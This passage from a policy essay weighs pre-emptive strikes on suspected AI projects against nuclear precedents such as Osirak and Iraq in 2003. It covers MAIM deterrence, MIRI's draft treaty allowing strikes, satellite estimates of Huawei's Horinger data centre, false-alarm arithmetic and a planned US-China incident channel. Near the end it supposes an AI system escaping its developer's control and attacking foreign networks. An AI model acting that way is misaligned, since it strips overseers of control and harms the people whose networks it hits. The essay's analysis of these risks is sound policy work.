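These cases are also famous because someone attacked, and anyone who studied only attacks would conclude that deadlines nearly always lead to force. Officials who let a deadline pass usually get less attention, but Fuhrmann gives several examples. In the 1970s the Soviet Union saw what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack a key plant. The United States did not respond positively, and no attack took place. India called off a strike on Pakistan's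 enrichment plant at the last minute. In 1994 American officials were "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme, according to William Perry, then secretary of defence, but made a deal instead.

A few well-documented cases can still disprove a simple rule. Bush's refusal in 2007 shows that a deadline does not compel a leader to accept weak evidence. Records of meetings can also show how officials reasoned, which a percentage cannot. But researchers cannot estimate from these cases how often a deadline changes a decision. They would need comparable records of the occasions when governments waited, and many of those are probably still secret.

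## Acting early against suspected AI projects

Some writers expect governments to face the same choice over AI that they have faced over reactors. Since 2025 they have argued about what a state would do if a rival seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. One group predicts sabotage, and another has drafted a treaty that would let its members bomb data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. In either case, outsiders would have to judge what those computers were doing.

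### Who expects or proposes attacks

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to disrupt any rival AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reasoned that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, and that a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. If every government expects this response, none should make such a bid.

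MAIM's proponents present it as a form of deterrence, not a call to attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that building superintelligence would tempt states to sabotage one another anyway, and that agreed warning steps and inspections would make this less dangerous. But it also says disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help.

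In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates MAIM's prediction from its recommendation and estimates how likely the prediction is. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. He then gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and multiplying them makes MAIM about 25% likely.

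The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed enforcing a ban by force in 2023, when he wrote in Time that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) turned this into legal text. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt and ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train.

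Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes, against both members and non-members. The attacker needs "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

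Article XII does not specify how likely a violation must be before a government may strike. It also makes an attack easier to start than an inspection. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need approval from both initial members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, while a single government could attack without asking the council. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will prevent this. An accused state must reply within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit approved inspectors within 24 hours. As precedents for the article, they cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, but they do not discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq in that discussion.

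### Why the time to act might be short

The main reason to act early is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A small lead might then grow into a decisive one before anybody could catch up. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while one of their critics thinks it could take days to weeks. A rival could collect evidence, negotiate and still act if the recursion took months to years, but might not even notice one that took days to weeks.

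The chance to strike a reactor ended when it started up, long before there could be a bomb. An AI project might remain open to attack until it succeeded, but the chance to strike might then be gone for good, since a state with superintelligence might be able to block any attack. That chance could end earlier if the owner moved its computers underground or spread them over many sites.

Detection also gets harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. If that continues, a project that needs 9,000 chips today will need 1,000 in two years and about 330 in three. A government that relies on spotting large buildings therefore has a reason to act before such projects can fit in smaller ones.

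In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that there will be a decisive moment. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Many of its advantages would take years to become useful, because people would still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the goods. If that is right, no government would need to strike in a particular month. But Mazarr accepts that leaders might act rashly if they expected a sudden jump.

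### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing power from public sources and commercial satellite images.

They began with the cooling equipment, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat that must be removed. They calculated from the type, size and number of cooling units that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They left out another group of nearly identical buildings that had far fewer cooling towers. They then looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images, and found signs that three of the four buildings were running.

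They could not see the chips, so they inferred the types from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much.

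Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a few photographs to date the site's first land clearing to October 2023 and its first working building to June 2025, twenty months later. This suggests that nobody could build such a site by surprise. But the images do not show what the computers are doing. Even a correct equipment list would not settle that, because Huawei's own documents describe the servers as designed both for training large models and for running finished ones.

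| Question | Evidence available from outside | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre? | Satellite images, company announcements | Strong |
| Is it running? | Vapour, moving fans, parked cars | Fairly strong |
| How much computing power does it have? | Cooling units, chip sales | Within a factor of about four at Horinger |
| Is it training a model or serving customers? | Nothing in the images | Needs spies, insiders or inspectors |
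| What can the model do, and what algorithms does it use? | Nothing in the images | Hard to predict even for its developers |

Analysts disagree more about the capacity of whole countries than of single sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China and reports that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ 15-fold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

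Size may also be a poor measure of what an AI project can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government that had judged DeepSeek by its number of chips would have underestimated it. MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training run.

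Spies could fill some of these gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. That probably helps China more than the United States, because Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches people much more freely. So the two rivals could have evidence of very different quality, and the side that knew less would have more reason to fear the worst.

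### Why a reactor is easier to judge

The al-Kibar photographs narrowed down what the building was for, while a photograph of rows of servers would prove only that a building was a data centre. Osirak is a closer parallel because the dispute there was also about use. But Iraq would have had to misuse the reactor in front of French technicians, whereas the owner of a data centre might switch it from serving customers to a forbidden training run by changing the software.

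A reactor also has a start-up date. Data centres have opening dates too, and Epoch AI expects the fourth Horinger building to start operating in December 2026, but nothing dangerous has to happen that day. The danger would begin when a particular training run or recursive self-improvement started, which might not change anything visible on the roof.

### Two hundred data centres

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 200 large data centres operate under an agreement and two of them are breaking it. A test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the results would be:

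| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 violators | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 198 others | 9.9 | 188.1 |

Fewer than two of the about 12 flagged sites are violators, so each has only about a 15% chance of being one. A government that attacked them all would hit about ten innocent data centres. If the test catches each of the two violators independently, there is still a 19% chance that the attacks would miss at least one.

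If a site also failed a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability would rise to 77%. If both tests relied on the same estimates of chip sales, the second would add very little, as with the three reports about uranium from Niger.

These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a flag of this kind is a better reason to inspect a site than to bomb it. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, which would cover all 12 sites even if they were all in one country.

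### The lessons of 2003

In 2003, officials treated weapons that Iraq could not account for as weapons it had. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI chips. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, and Horinger had used only about 11% of the stock by August. An analyst who could not find some of the others might conclude that they were in a secret project. But they might be in small office clusters, in a warehouse or broken, or the sales estimate might be wrong.

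Analysts can infer more from missing AI chips, though, than they could from missing anthrax in Iraq. A few litres of anthrax are dangerous and easy to hide, whereas a few dozen chips are not enough to train a leading model, and 100,000 need buildings, power and cooling that satellites can see. If a careful search finds no such building, that is fairly good evidence that nobody has gathered the missing chips in one place. This evidence will weaken as better algorithms make it possible to train a leading model on a smaller cluster.

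Proving a negative would be even harder for an AI developer than it was for Iraq. Training produces a computer file of numbers, called weights, that make the model work. A company can delete this file in front of inspectors, but it cannot prove that no copy exists. A government also cannot show that none of its researchers has thought of a better algorithm. An accused state might also face the cheater's dilemma, in which every admission brings new suspicion.

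The accused could explain its holdings more easily than Iraq could, because AI chips have ordinary civilian uses and VX nerve agent does not. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, so a Chinese company can give a good reason for owning a very large number of chips and cite its customers and accounts as evidence. It can also have an innocent reason to keep inspectors out, since they might steal its designs. Refusing inspection is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it would be at a weapons depot. Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by monitoring how chips are used from now on, without requiring a complete account of past use. The MIRI draft relies on this approach, with continuing access to large clusters and, later, tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

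Doubts about the evidence could fail to reach the public, as they did in October 2002. In a harmless example, the subtitle of the Horinger work puts the site at roughly 7% of the size of Colossus 2, but the 90% range implies about 3 to 12%, even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact. Cottier and Bye print the range and publish their calculations, which is much more than the CIA did in 2002, and anyone can buy similar satellite images to check their work. But evidence about what a model can do would probably come from a spy or an insider, and a government would keep it secret. The MIRI draft requires an attacker to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence or who disagreed.

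Washington largely chose its own deadline in March 2003, and a government worried about AI could do the same by choosing a forecast. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. An official who wanted to act could quote only the 2028 date. Such deadlines tend to lower the standard of proof whether or not they are real. Unlike the Iraq deadline, one set by rapid AI self-improvement would be real, and the process might begin without any visible sign. A sceptic about AI therefore could not be nearly as sure that nothing was about to happen as a sceptic about Iraq could be in 2003.

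Copying also limits what a strike can achieve, because a developer, unlike the owner of a reactor, can keep copies of its model in several cities and restore the last saved version after an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and concludes that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Destroying chips would do more damage if powerful states also blocked the supply of new ones, which Hendrycks and Khoja think they could do for months or years. A strike would achieve the most before training had finished, when the evidence about the finished model would be weakest.

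### The "hair-trigger" warning and the reply

The first major criticism of MAIM appeared within days of the proposal. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They saw no obvious threshold for an attack and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They also thought that neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons.

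Wildeford similarly argues, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that AI research has no event as clear as the nuclear attack that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent. A government knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but AI research advances gradually. Companies already use AI to help develop its successors, and they can hand over a little more of the work each month.

In a scenario AI Frontiers describes, a government that thinks its rival is near a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack. The rival knows this and may attack first. The two could end up fighting over a project that was years from success or was only meant to provide cloud computing.

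Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They propose full automation of AI research as a red line. They also argue that a line need not be precise to deter, since rivals have not brought down the American power grid even though they can't be sure how Washington would respond. A government could begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show its limits before any missile strike.

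The answer about the race is partly right, because fear of a rival's AI does not depend on a doctrine. But a doctrine can make acting on that fear more respectable, and Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. A government that expects less criticism for a mistaken attack will attack on less evidence. The argument about starting small is stronger, because a mistaken cyberattack does much less harm than a mistaken bombing. It is reasonable to require less proof for a cyberattack, as long as the other side also regards it as small.

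Their account of what would count as proof is less convincing. If a rival hardened its project against sabotage and rejected demands for transparency, they write, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. An innocent company would also protect its data centres if foreign governments were threatening to sabotage them, and it might refuse to show those governments its designs. Analysts misread Iraq's obstruction in much the same way.

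MIRI sees a circular argument here too. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross a line, but they cannot tell who has crossed it without inspections. MIRI proposes moving the line back to something visible, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would make violations much easier to prove, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

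As in the nuclear case, the drawback of an earlier line is that it covers more innocent activity. A treaty partly solves this for its members. If they have promised not to build unmonitored clusters, building one breaks the promise, and nobody has to prove what it was for. But Article XII also applies to states that never signed. They would be in much the same position as Iraq in 2002, having to meet a burden of proof that others had set.

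Some of the critics would prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI systems more resilient. Such protection conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. It would make a mistaken attack less tempting, but it would also make it harder to stop a project that really was dangerous, so the choice depends mainly on which risk a government fears more.

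### Whether a miss is worse than a false alarm

The strongest argument for acting on weak evidence is that failing to act could be irreversible. A state that attacks a data centre by mistake can apologise and pay compensation, but if it overlooks a project that produces uncontrollable superintelligence, humanity may not survive to correct the error. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

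Each flagged data centre has a 15% chance of being a violator. Under the decision rule, a government with no chance of learning more should strike if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If waiting has a 90% chance of settling the question in time, the miss has to be 55 times as bad. Anyone who believes that the alternative is extinction will easily accept that a miss is that much worse in either case, and following the rule would then mean attacking mostly innocent sites.

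One problem with this is that the 10% is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, not the chance that a particular building is about to produce it. Most violations would not come close to that. The MIRI draft sets its limit below the level of models companies had released by 2025, so a site could break the rule by training something no more dangerous than those models.

The second is that a false alarm could also be catastrophic. Neither Iraq nor Syria could have answered an Israeli raid with nuclear weapons, but an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one, could lead to nuclear war. Delaney treats this as one of the main possible outcomes and concludes that reasonable people will rank the dangers differently. When both errors could be enormous, it is very hard to say whether one is 5.5 times worse than the other, and small changes in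 the guesses reverse the answer. Better evidence is then more useful than a better formula, and this favours inspections and early, limited warnings over a plan to strike.

### Gulf data centres and the incident channel

In March 2026, during the war that began on 28 February, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf. The attacks showed that a state at war will target data centres, and that they are as exposed as other large buildings. They support the claim that sabotage is physically possible.

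Iran's attacks provide little evidence about the rest of the MAIM argument. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether a suspected AI project justified starting one, or how much proof that would take. Damaging some sites in small neighbouring states is also far easier than stopping AI development in the United States or China.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement that limits AI projects or lets either inspect the other's, but they have started to talk. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The presidents' summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both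 governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as still planned and said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

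A working channel could prevent some mistakes. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign networks, a quick call might persuade the victim that nobody had ordered the attack. A call would help much less if one government suspected another of secretly training a forbidden model. The accused government would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the other would need an inspector to find out.
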